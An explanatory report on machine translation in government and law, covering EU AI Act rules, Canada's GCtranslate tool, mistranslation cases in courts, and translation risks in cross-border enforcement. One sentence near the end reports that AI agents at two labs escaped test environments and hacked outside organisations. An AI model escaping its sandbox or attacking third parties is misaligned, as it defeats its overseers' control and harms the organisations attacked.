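For some systems, companies now answer to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of national authorities. These include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A company may decline a "simple request" for information from the AI Office, but if it replies, the information must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office requests the information by formal decision, the company must reply.

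The rules on omissions are not quite consistent. When the AI Office sends a simple request, Article 75a requires it to warn of fines for "incorrect or misleading" information. Only a formal decision must also mention "incomplete" information. Yet Article 75c allows fines for incomplete information in reply to any request, so a company could be fined if a translation omits a paragraph from its reply, even if the reply was voluntary.

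A company that gives wrong information can face more than a single fine. During an inspection it has ordered by decision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties until the company gives correct or complete answers. If the Office closed a case because the company promised changes, it can reopen the case if the company's information was wrong. It can do so whatever caused the mistake, so a translation error could be enough to reopen a settled case.

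### Whether the Act regulates translation tools

An ordinary translation tool is not a high-risk system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include translation as such, but lighter duties still apply. A company whose staff translate with an AI tool is a deployer, and the amended Article 4 requires it to support their AI literacy, though it need not guarantee any particular level. The company could meet part of this duty by teaching staff to check numbers and exceptions against the source text.

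Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it. Tools already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The article exempts systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Whether this covers translation tools is debatable, because a good translation changes the words but keeps the meaning. If it does, translation tools would be exempt because they are supposed to preserve meaning, even though they sometimes fail to.

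Tools made for high-risk settings are harder to classify. Suppose a company sells welfare offices software that translates applicants' letters before an official decides whether they qualify for benefits. Deciding who qualifies is on the high-risk list. The company could argue that its tool only translates and does not evaluate anybody. If that failed, it could claim an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that perform a "preparatory task". Recital 53 gives examples, including indexing, searching and the "translation of initial documents".

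There is a good case for this exemption. A person still makes the decision and can ask for a better translation if something looks odd. The high-risk rules are expensive to follow. If they covered every translation tool, some offices might go back to waiting a long time for human translators, or leave letters in foreign languages unread. Human translators also make mistakes, and the Act does not regulate them.

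But translation differs from the other examples in the recital. If an indexing tool puts a letter in the wrong folder, the official can still open the letter and read it. If a translation tool turns "I have not worked since March" into "I have worked since March", an official who cannot read the original has no reason to doubt the result. The decision is then based on a fact supplied by the tool. It makes sense to call translation preparatory only if somebody checks it before the decision.

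The word "initial" could mean the first documents in a file, whatever their importance, or documents that an official needs to understand only roughly at first, for example to send them to the right department. The second meaning fits the recital's reasoning better, because the exemption rests on preparatory tasks having very little impact on the later assessment. A recital is not binding by itself, so a court could limit the example to documents of the second kind. The opposing argument is that Article 6(3) applies once a system meets any one of its conditions, and the recital expressly treats translation as meeting the condition for preparatory tasks.

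A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Before the 2026 amendment, it also had to publish a short summary of its reasons and a list of the countries where it offered the system. The amendment removed both requirements, so an applicant who suspects a bad translation can still find out which exemption the provider used, but not why the provider thought it applied.

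The exemption matters even more when an authority uses a general chatbot for the same job. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. If translating evidence for a benefits decision is high-risk, a welfare office that pastes letters into a chatbot might have to meet requirements meant for software companies. If recital 53 exempts the translation, the office has hardly any duties under the Act for it, and the applicant has to rely on other legal protections, such as the right to a fair procedure.

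## Governments and courts that relied on automated translation

Government offices, police officers and witnesses already use machine translation for official business. A Canadian federal tool has translated more than 300 million words, and courts in two American cases excluded evidence because police had asked for consent through Google Translate. None of the known incidents concerns an AI law, but software certainly produced the translations involved, which is not certain for the errors corrected in the AI Act. Some incidents are much better documented than others, with sources ranging from government rules and a tribunal's own words to a passing remark in the trade press.

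### Canada's own translation tool

Canada's federal government works in English and French, and both versions of its laws have equal force. Its Translation Bureau, part of Public Services and Procurement Canada, translates for other departments. By late 2024, staff were putting potentially sensitive material into free online translators, which alarmed the Bureau. *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) reports this, citing an internal presentation obtained through an access-to-information request. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* warns that the servers behind such tools are often abroad and may store the text.

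The Bureau therefore built GCtranslate, which translates between English and French. The department launched it internally in June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025) announced a pilot in six departments and agencies that September. Government-wide deployment began on 30 April 2026 and will continue until March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). The minister announced the deployment on 18 June 2026.

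The Bureau trained GCtranslate on its own translators' work. This should help with routine federal documents, as similar training helped eTranslation with the European Central Bank's texts. Staff may use it for documents up to "Protected B", a security level that covers many personal files.

The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, dated 21 May 2026, makes GCtranslate the default AI tool for routine internal translation. Institutions must have a professional translator review high-impact translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. For other texts, the notice strongly recommends a review but does not require one.

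Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, a set of slides for staff, lists acts, regulations, contracts and health advisories among the texts in which errors could have serious consequences. It lists e-mails between colleagues, Teams messages and minutes of internal meetings as suitable uses. Under these rules, nobody should publish a Canadian AI law that only GCtranslate has translated. But the minutes of an internal meeting may later become evidence in a lawsuit, and by then nobody may remember that the French version was an unedited machine translation.

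### What is known about GCtranslate's errors

Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) warns staff that the tool "may generate errors or inaccuracies". The department's slides give the example of "Bin" translated as "Poubelle", which means a rubbish bin and would be wrong for a storage bin or a person called Bin.

On 3 November 2026, *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes*, an article on the technology news site MobileSyrup, reported "a ton of translating errors" in the tool's first six months. The tool was almost 17 months old by then, so the six months probably began with the government-wide roll-out.

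"A ton" is not an error rate, and with so much text even a very good system would make many mistakes. Assume that sentences average 20 words and that one in 10,000 contains a critical error. The 300 million words that GCtranslate had translated by June 2026 would then contain about 1,500 critical errors:

300,000,000 / 20 / 10,000 = 1,500

A journalist who found a hundred translation errors would have a good story, but could not tell from that alone whether the tool was better or worse than a human translator. Most of the errors might also be in emails, where they would do little harm.

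The department reports that more than 90% of users are satisfied. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who use the tool to write in their second language may not notice when it leaves out a condition. They can judge its speed and convenience much better.

The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, the union that represents about 800 federal translators, interpreters and terminologists, has a less favourable view. It complains that AI increasingly produces translations that nobody reviews, according to Vachon (2026), in *Fédéral*, published on 7 December by the French-language news outlet ONFR. Antoine Hersberger, who represents the translators in the union's leadership, told Vachon that clients often expect hundreds of thousands of words within a few days. If a translator produces 2,000 words a day, 200,000 words would take 100 working days, so carefully reviewing every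 sentence is hardly possible on such a schedule.

The rules allow unreviewed translations for internal use, so Hersberger's complaint does not necessarily mean that departments are breaking them. The problem would be more serious if the unreviewed texts were going to the public. The complaint also covers Parliament, which is probably outside the scope of the notice.

The registrar's office at the Supreme Court of Canada translated several decisions with machine translation tools and found errors and inconsistencies, according to National Magazine's *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings*. For legal texts, this test is a more neutral source than the department or the union. It predates GCtranslate, so it is better evidence of the risk of using machine translation for judgments than of GCtranslate's quality.

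The union's president, Nathan Prier, goes further in The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*, describing current technology as "far from being able to independently translate complex legal or technical texts". That is probably too pessimistic about accuracy, since certified translators rated a machine translation of a Hong Kong judgment as more accurate than the official one. But one accurate translation does not make it safe to publish others without review.

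### The 339 posts

The Translation Bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). The bureau cites financial viability as the reason in its business plan for 2025 to 2030. Demand for traditional translation has fallen because departments use free internet tools or pay for their own AI tools.

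The union argues that the cuts will mainly harm French speakers, because more than 90% of federal translations are from English into French. It warns of a "two-tier system" in which francophones get worse public services. On 20 October 2026, three unions and several opposition members of Parliament held a joint press conference to oppose the plan (Rebei, *« Le français en paye le prix »*, 2026). Collective bargaining was about to begin, so the unions had a reason to put their case strongly. Their members also see more of the translations than anyone else.

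Mario Morneau, a spokesperson for the department, replied that the Bureau would make the reduction through retirements and resignations. It would affect administrative and management jobs as well as translators, and the number could change with demand. In Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants*, another spokesperson said that the tool lets translators concentrate on "complex, high-value government content".

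Relying on retirements and resignations avoids layoffs, but it does not address the concern about French. Quality depends on whether enough translators remain to review the important texts. Reevely and Hemmadi put federal translation staff at 1,300. The planned reduction equals 26% of that, but the share of translators who leave should be smaller because some of the posts are administrative.

The need for review can grow even when demand for translation falls. If a department used to order 100 translations from the Bureau and now produces 500 with GCtranslate, the Bureau gets fewer orders but there is more text that somebody should check. The government plans to retrain GCtranslate periodically on data that professionals have selected and corrected, but the tool partly replaces those professionals, and with fewer of them there may be less new material of that quality.

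Kelly Burke, Canada's official languages commissioner, told The Canadian Press that AI can be useful for translation if a qualified professional is involved to avoid errors. The policy notice meets that condition for high-impact texts but not for other texts.

### An arrest, two searches and a witness letter

Outside Canada, the known incidents mostly involve individuals, and their consequences are easier to trace.

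| Incident | What the software did | Official response | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest in the West Bank, 2017 | Turned "good morning" into "attack them" | Police released the man | Weak: a later summary of press reports |
| *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, 2018 | Asked to "look for" a car instead of searching it | Federal court excluded the evidence | Fair: a later summary of a court ruling |
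| Carmenates case, Pennsylvania, 2021 | Left out or garbled a driver's answers | Appeal court upheld the exclusion of the evidence | Fair: a later summary of a court ruling |
| *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2026 | Left a chatbot's offer of more help in a letter | Judge criticised the lawyers who filed it | Good: the ruling's own words |

The first three accounts come from *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a professional interpreter's blog. Interpreters compete with this software, and the post covers only failures, so it does not show how translation tools usually perform. But it gives names and dates for the two American cases, which anyone can check against the rulings.

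In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the Israeli police took the post for a threat. They arrested the man and questioned him for several hours. According to press reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. Facebook acknowledged the error and apologised.

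No court ruled on the arrest, so it set no legal precedent. One person who knew Arabic could have prevented the arrest by reading a few words. The photograph, which showed a bulldozer, may have made the false translation seem more plausible.

The Kansas case depended on how Google Translate rendered the word "search". On 21 September 2017, a highway patrol officer stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very little English, and used the program on a laptop to talk to him. When the officer typed "Can I search the car?", the program produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?". The sentence is grammatical, but "buscar" means to look for something, and Spanish has another verb, "registrar", for a police search. Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the officer found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

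When someone later put the Spanish sentence back through Google Translate, it became "Can I find the car?". The officer could have done this check at the roadside in a few seconds, though it can miss errors that the program repeats in reverse. On 4 June 2018, the federal court ruled that Cruz-Zamora had not given sufficiently clear and voluntary consent, and excluded the drugs as evidence.

American prosecutors have to prove that consent was voluntary, and a doubtful translation makes that harder. The court therefore did not need to be sure that Cruz-Zamora had misunderstood the question. He may have understood it, since a driver standing beside his car may well guess what a police officer wants. The same mistranslation could have been harmless in a conversation that did not affect anyone's rights.

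The Pennsylvania stop, on 12 December 2018, went worse. A state trooper passed his phone back and forth with Vismani Canales Carmenates, who spoke only Spanish. Google Translate left out some of the driver's long answers and turned another into words that included "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper still relied on the program for consent to search the luggage and the car, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle.

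A Pennsylvania court excluded the evidence, and the state's Superior Court upheld that decision on 14 December 2021. It found that the driver had not consented knowingly, intelligently and voluntarily. Instead of relying on machine translation, the trooper could have handed over a form, which would have covered the legally important question without any live translation.

These rulings concern consent, where the exact meaning of the question and the answer matters. They do not ban translation programs from police work. When an officer uses a phone to ask whether somebody needs an ambulance, waiting for an interpreter could be more dangerous than a clumsy translation.

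### AA and the asylum cases

On 5 October 2026, the First-tier Tribunal, which hears immigration and asylum appeals in the UK, issued its ruling in *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The case concerns a witness in an asylum appeal. Lee (2026), a barrister who writes about AI in the courts, quotes the ruling at length in *AA v SOSHD*.

The appellant was challenging the refusal of his protection claim. A witness identified as YR wrote in a letter that he had taken part in political activities with the appellant in Egypt and that the appellant was a member of the Muslim Brotherhood. YR first told the judge that someone had helped him write the letter and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed a sentence at the end offering to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or to use "more neutral wording".

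When asked about it, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT. His daughter had then compared the English with the Arabic. The judge found it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had to notice the sentence, because the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter. The other side argued that YR's account went further than the appellant's own, not that the machine translation made the evidence less reliable.

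The case does not establish that ChatGPT mistranslated anything. The stray sentence was technically a hallucination, but it looks like ordinary chatbot conversation and did not change YR's account. The case is better evidence of weak review. The sentence was in plain English at the end of the letter, yet it was still there after the daughter had compared the two versions and the solicitors had filed the letter.

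The sentence also leaves some doubt about whether ChatGPT translated the text or drafted it, since a chatbot might make such an offer after doing either. The judge initially suspected that ChatGPT had drafted it. Comparing YR's Arabic original with the English would show whether ChatGPT had made the evidence stronger, weaker or more formal, so anyone who submits a machine translation has good reason to keep the original and file both.

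Translation mistakes in asylum claims can be especially harmful because the applicant generally has to establish the claim. An unclear translation weakened the prosecution's case in the American searches, but in an asylum interview a wrong date or an omitted "not" could make a truthful applicant seem inconsistent. This is an inference, since this did not happen in AA.

Other reports of asylum cases are much weaker. BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings*, a Canadian technology news article, mentions in a single clause that refugee and asylum claims in the United States were mistranslated. Researchers could follow this up, but it does not show what happened in any particular case.

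### The benefits of official use

The main benefit of translation software is that it can translate text for which no translator would have been available. In its early months, GCtranslate had about 800 users a day and translated about a million words daily, which would take 500 translators working at 2,000 words a day each. Most departments would not hire translators for Teams messages, so without the software staff would write in one language and colleagues would have to read it as best they could.

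In a talk for the Canada School of Public Service, Zepporah Toh reported that the tool had translated four times the Bureau's usual annual volume in three months. Capital Current reports a total of more than 60 million words for roughly that period, which would put the Bureau's annual volume at about 15 million words, or 11,500 for each of 1,300 employees. A translator could finish that many in about six days, so the claim makes more sense if Toh was comparing the tool's output with what the Bureau normally translates for this one department. Toh also warned that manual and AI translation are not comparable.

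The savings are just as easy to exaggerate. The government saves money when the tool replaces a paid order or gives a translator a usable first draft. But nobody would have paid to translate most of these texts, so the government did not save the $36 million that 300 million words would cost at the Hong Kong study's professional rate of about 12 cents a word.

The *Lettre ouverte à la ministre des Services publics et de l'Approvisionnement*, an open letter against an earlier federal translation tool, calls machine translation a valuable way to save time and money and to make terminology consistent. It acknowledges that the Bureau had already cut its costs by giving the technology to professional translators. But it objects to giving the tool to people who know only one of the languages and cannot correct the result.

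GCtranslate is also more secure than the tools it replaces. If the government withdrew it, many staff would probably go back to free websites instead of ordering professional translations. The errors would remain, and confidential text could end up on foreign servers again.

With ChatGPT, YR could write his evidence for the tribunal in the language he knew best. A professional translation would have been safer, but an asylum applicant or a volunteer witness may be unable to pay for one. Without machine translation, some people would have to write in poor English or submit nothing, so a strict ban on machine-translated evidence could exclude truthful witnesses. Requiring the original text and a note about the software would cost almost nothing and make errors easier to find.

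### Why cases do not give an error rate

A handful of cases can prove that a translation error led to an arrest or an invalid search, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the successful translations or the unnoticed errors. The same number of known cases could come from very different situations, as these invented figures show.

| | Reliable tool, wide use | Unreliable tool, limited use |
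|---|---|---|
| Translations | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful errors | 100 (0.01%) | 300 (3%) |
| Share of the errors that become public | 3% | 1% |
| Known cases | 3 | 3 |

The second tool is 300 times more likely to make a harmful error, but a newspaper reader would learn of three cases with either tool. A rise in reports would be as ambiguous as the rise in EU corrections, especially while more people are starting to use the tools.

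How a case reaches court also affects which errors become known. In the American searches, the defence had a reason to examine the Spanish because the police had found something incriminating. If a search finds nothing, the driver usually leaves, and no court asks whether the consent was valid. The known cases therefore provide little information about innocent drivers who misunderstood the same question.

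Case reports probably also underreport omissions, because they are harder to notice than absurd errors. If ChatGPT had left out a sentence about the appellant's politics instead of adding an offer of help, the judge might never have learned that software had translated YR's letter.

Canada could obtain a much better estimate from GCtranslate. The government's June release states that translators assess the quality of the tool's results, so the Bureau may already have some of the necessary data. It would need a random sample of real translations, because documents that users complain about would make the tool look worse than it is. If translators checked 3,000 randomly chosen sentences and found no critical error, the true rate would very probably be below one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the chance of finding none would be only about 5%:

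0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In practice the sample should be larger and include many different documents, because errors tend to cluster and checkers miss some. The Bureau would have to sample public and legal texts separately, or a huge number of harmless e-mails would dominate the result. It should also mix in translations by its own staff, without telling the checkers which are which, so that it can compare the machine's error rate with the staff's.

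## Cross-border enforcement through translated documents

Companies sell AI systems across the EU, but most of the officials who supervise them work for national authorities. An official in Lisbon may have to judge a Czech company's product from test reports written in Czech, then convince colleagues in 26 other countries that it is unsafe. The AI Act sets deadlines for much of this work but no common language, so officials have a good reason to use machine translation. A company will probably protest a translation error that harms it, but there may be nobody with a reason to look for an error that helps it.

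### From one state's finding to an EU-wide ban

Each member state has to appoint at least one market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that these authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. Their procedure for risky systems, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, works like this:

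1. An authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it.
2. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
3. If the problem extends to other countries, the authority tells the Commission and the other states what it found and ordered.
4. If the company does not do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country and sends out a fuller notice. This covers the system's origin and supply chain, the alleged breach, the measures taken and the company's arguments.
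5. The Commission and the other states' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system too.

If somebody objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to consult both sides and decide within six months of the notice, or within 60 days for a banned practice. Under Article 74, authorities can propose joint investigations, with or without the Commission, into high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in two or more states.

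An authority often needs foreign documents before it can make a finding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), its general law on product checks, requires market surveillance authorities to help each other. An authority that cannot get information itself can ask a counterpart abroad, which has 30 days to supply it. If the two authorities can't agree on a language, each writes in its own and translates what it receives. The recipient then always has the original, but the sender cannot correct the translation because it never sees it.

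These language rules cover only requests for help. Article 79 does not specify the language of the notices that start the objection period or who should translate them.

### A hypothetical file

Suppose that in 2028, when the rules for high-risk recruitment systems apply, the Portuguese authority examines a program that ranks job applicants. A Czech provider sells it in several countries, and an employer in Lisbon uses it. The file has 20,000 words, mostly in Czech. Two of its sentences matter most: "The provider did not test the system on applicants over 55" and "The deployer switched off the warning about unreliable scores". A machine translation could drop the "not" from the first or write "provider" for "deployer" in the second.

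| Where the error occurs | Effect of the missing "not" | Effect of "provider" for "deployer" | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese translation of the Czech file | The authority thinks the provider ran the test and may drop the case | The authority blames the provider for the employer's decision | A Czech speaker; for the wrong party, also the provider |
| Another state's translation of the notice | The notice seems to contradict itself | Officials there examine the product and ignore the employers that use it | A reader who asks Lisbon about it |
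| Translations used to decide on objections | A state may object to a justified ban | States may accept a ban for the wrong reason | The Commission, if somebody objects |
| Joint investigation | Teams disagree about whether the test took place | Teams question the wrong company's staff | Investigators who read Czech |

A translation error that names the wrong party is easier to catch at the start because the company can respond. Article 18 of the 2019 regulation requires an authority to give exact reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to allow the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. The Czech provider would surely reply that it had never touched the warning. But if the missing "not" makes the provider look innocent, it has no reason to object. The older applicants whom the program treats unfairly have reason to object, but they have probably never seen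 the file.

An error at the start also does the most damage, because every later document repeats it. If only the Latvian translation of the notice is wrong, the Portuguese decision is still based on the correct facts, and the error affects only what Latvia does.

Translation errors are a particular problem during the objection period because they can keep officials from objecting. The notice has to include the company's defence. Suppose the provider argued "we did not change the model after certification", and several translations dropped the "not". The defence would then read as a confession, and officials who might have objected would let the deadline pass. Article 79 does not require anyone to show the company these translations. The 2019 regulation adds to the problem because it requires authorities to presume that a product found unlawful in one state is unlawful everywhere, unless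 their own investigation has shown otherwise, so a mistaken finding can spread without anyone rereading the Czech file.

Confusing the parties can even send a case to the wrong regulator. The AI Office supervises most systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model. But under the amended text from the Future of Life Institute, it supervises the deployer of such a system only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If the Czech company had built its program on its own model, the Portuguese authority could still act against the employer, but it would have to ask the AI Office to act against the Czech company. If a mistranslation put the blame on the provider, the case would go to the AI Office in Brussels, which could take up to four months to reply that it would not act.

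The company would have trouble tracing the mistake, because its right to see the AI Office's file does not cover letters between the Office and national authorities. But it would see the Office's preliminary findings before any decision against it, so it could dispute a false accusation even if it never learned the source.

### What older systems show

European authorities were exchanging translated documents long before the AI Act. The Internal Market Information System (IMI) connects authorities that check matters such as professional qualifications and the posting of workers abroad. More than 12,000 authorities had registered by January 2021, according to EU Monitor. The European Commission's *Internal Market Information System (IMI)* (2020) describes how the system reduces the need for translation. An official chooses from questions that already exist in every EU language, so a question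 selected in Lithuanian appears in an approved Portuguese version. The other authority can often choose its answer in the same way. If either official adds a comment in their own words, the system offers a machine translation.

This divides the risk sensibly. "Is this person a registered doctor?" always means the same thing, so one careful translation serves thousands of cases. But unusual facts, which often decide a case, end up in the free text, where there is no approved wording. Under the system's founding law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1024/2012* (2012), the Commission should supply translation tools if they are available, secure enough and reasonably priced.

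The clearest official evidence of translation problems comes from criminal cases. A judge or prosecutor can use a European Investigation Order to ask another EU country to gather evidence, for example by searching a house. The requesting authority fills in a standard form and has it translated. The Council of the European Union's *Final report on the tenth round of mutual evaluations* (2024) summarises what experts heard when they visited the 25 participating countries between January 2023 and April 2024. Many countries had difficulties with translation. Some of the translations they received, including machine translations, were so poor that officials could hardly work out the facts or what the other country wanted. The officials usually asked for an explanation or a new translation, which delayed the case.

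The report does not count the poor translations, distinguish machine translations from human ones, or measure the delays. It finds that the system generally works well, so poor translation seems to be more a regular nuisance than a cause of failure. But the complaints concern visibly bad translations, so, like the court cases described earlier, they probably underrepresent fluent errors such as a missing "not".

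The same evaluation contains a good argument for machine translation. Qualified translators for some languages were expensive or hard to find, and in a few situations authorities apparently could not issue an order because nobody could translate it. A rough machine translation with the original attached would have been better than no request. The report recommends attaching the original so that the recipient can retranslate doubtful passages. It also attributes some bad translations to confusing originals, which a better translator could not have fixed.

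Eurojust's *European Investigation Order* reports that the EU agency, which helps prosecutors work together, handled 6,711 cases involving these orders in 2025, of which 2,751 were new. In some cases, it helped obtain clarifications that the other country needed before it could act, though orders can be unclear for many reasons besides translation.

The rules for arrest warrants are stricter. A country that issues a European arrest warrant must translate it into an official language of the arresting country, or another language it accepts. If the arrested person understands neither version, Directive 2010/64 entitles them to a translation. The directive also entitles suspects in ordinary criminal cases to a written translation of essential documents, including the charge, the judgment and any decision to detain them. The state pays for the translation even if the suspect is convicted. The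 translation must be good enough for fair proceedings, and the suspect can complain if it is not.

The directive does not forbid machine translation, which was much worse when the EU adopted the directive in 2010. Its standard is still open to interpretation. A training programme from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2024) includes a session for defence lawyers on the quality of translations and on which documents the directive covers. Companies under investigation for breaking the AI Act probably cannot rely on the directive, because market surveillance is an administrative procedure. But the directive's approach would suit AI cases too, since it reserves the strongest guarantees for the documents that determine what happens to someone.

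Data protection cases are closer to the AI Act in subject and procedure. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office usually leads the investigation. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. The authorities exchange documents through IMI, and the European Data Protection Board, which settles their disputes, works in English. If someone in Athens complains in Greek about a company based in Dublin, the Irish authority needs a translation before it can investigate. The Greek authority later has four weeks to understand a long English draft and decide whether to object. These cases are notoriously slow, and legal disagreements and staff shortages contribute to the delay as well as translation.

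### AI Act enforcement by December 2026

The national procedure had hardly begun by the end of 2026. Member states were due to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute counted nine that had appointed both types of authority required by the Act as of 17 June 2026, 12 that had made some progress and six that had appointed none. The Commission also publishes a list of contact points, one per country, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 on it in March. A Portuguese official with an urgent notice would have had trouble finding out where to send it, whatever its language.

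Some countries have divided enforcement among many offices. Ireland has given it to 15 existing bodies, and Finland's authorities include its energy regulator and medicines agency. This puts cases before people who know the products. But a small specialist office is less likely to have its own translators, so its staff are more likely to paste a foreign notice into whatever translation tool is available.

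The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so for now the national procedure is mainly useful against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules. The objection period for banned practices is only 30 days, which leaves the least time for careful translation.

The Commission has gone further with general-purpose models, which it supervises itself. In October 2026 it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the Act's first enforcement test. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) said that, as of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

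No known AI Act case has depended on a translation error. This is weak evidence about the risk, because there have been few cases and the two best-known ones concern companies that work in English. A national authority could also have corrected a bad translation without telling anyone. Language may still matter in the Commission's two cases. Lawyers already disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers these incidents, so they have good reason to compare the exemption's wording in all 24 languages.

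### What the remedies would cost

The costs below are for the hypothetical file, with a 2,000-word notice in Portuguese. They use the rate of about 12 cents a word that Xuan and Kit assumed for professional translation of Hong Kong judgments. European rates differ by language, and certified translators may charge more, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

| Remedy | What someone has to translate | Translation cost |
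|---|---|---|
| English as a common language | The notice, into English | $240 |
| Structured form | A 3,000-word form, into 23 other languages, once | $8,280 |
| Professional translation of the notice | 2,000 words, into 23 other languages | $5,520 |
| Professional translation of everything | 20,000 words, into 23 other languages | $55,200 |
| Disclosure of machine translation | One standard sentence | Almost nothing |

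**A common language** costs little per case, and English is the obvious choice. In the evaluation of investigation orders, officials from some countries said they would much rather receive good English than a poor translation into their own language. The main cost is less visible and comes from salaries and training, because officials have to read and write legal arguments in a second language. They will also make mistakes of their own. Some countries resist using a common language. A few had officially agreed to accept orders in an additional language, often English, but did not seem to do so in practice.

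A single English text also changes how errors spread. Assume that any translation of the notice has a 1% chance of containing a critical error. With 23 separate translations, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − 0.99²³ ≈ 0.21

With one English translation, the chance of an error is only 1%, but an error would mislead every reader who relied on the translation. On average, the same number of countries would have the wrong facts under either approach. With separate translations, the Latvian and Italian authorities may notice that theirs disagree. This is less likely if all of them use eTranslation, since the same system may make the same mistake in several languages. A single translation is more practical to check properly, which is probably worth more for a text this important.

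Structured forms would prevent both errors in the hypothetical file. The Portuguese official could tick "deployer" for whoever switched off the warning, and "no" for whether the provider had tested the system on older applicants. Article 79 already requires the notice to specify which of four kinds of breach is involved, so part of the form practically exists. Somebody would have to pay for the translation, the software, and updates whenever the law changes.

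Forms also cause mistakes. Eurojust (2020) credited the standard form for investigation orders, which exists in all EU languages, with helping countries cooperate, but stressed that officials have to fill it in properly. The later evaluation found that officials confused two of its sections and had to enter the same measure twice, and that many considered the form too long. If the Portuguese official ticks the wrong box, every country will receive an accurate translation of the error, so comparing the language versions will not reveal it.

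**Professional translation at set stages** is the most reliable remedy for the free text. The notice merits it because 26 countries rely on the notice to decide whether to object to a ban. Translating the whole file into every language would be wasteful, since most countries will never need it. Having professionals correct machine drafts would reduce the cost from $5,520 to about $1,840, at the rate of four cents a word in Xuan and Kit's example. Either sum is small compared with the loss from wrongly banning a product across the EU or leaving a discriminatory one on sale.

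Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A translator who produces 2,000 words a day could finish the notice in one day but would need ten working days for the whole file. That is two weeks, almost half of the 30-day objection period for a banned practice. The period starts when the authorities receive the notice, whether or not they can read it. The Portuguese authority should therefore have the notice translated before sending it, even if this delays the notice by a day or two.

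Disclosure is the easiest measure to adopt, but it achieves the least by itself. The European Labour Authority's page *Internal Market Information system (IMI)* offers a translation by eTranslation and links to information about machine translation. That is enough for a web page that explains a service, but an official deciding on a ban needs to know which passages a machine translated and whether anyone checked them. If every document carries the same general warning, people will soon stop reading it. A warning can also make them distrust a good translation.

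Disclosure is much more useful when the original is included, as the Council recommends for investigation orders. An official in Riga who doubts the sentence about older applicants could then ask a Czech speaker to check a dozen words instead of waiting for a new translation of the file.
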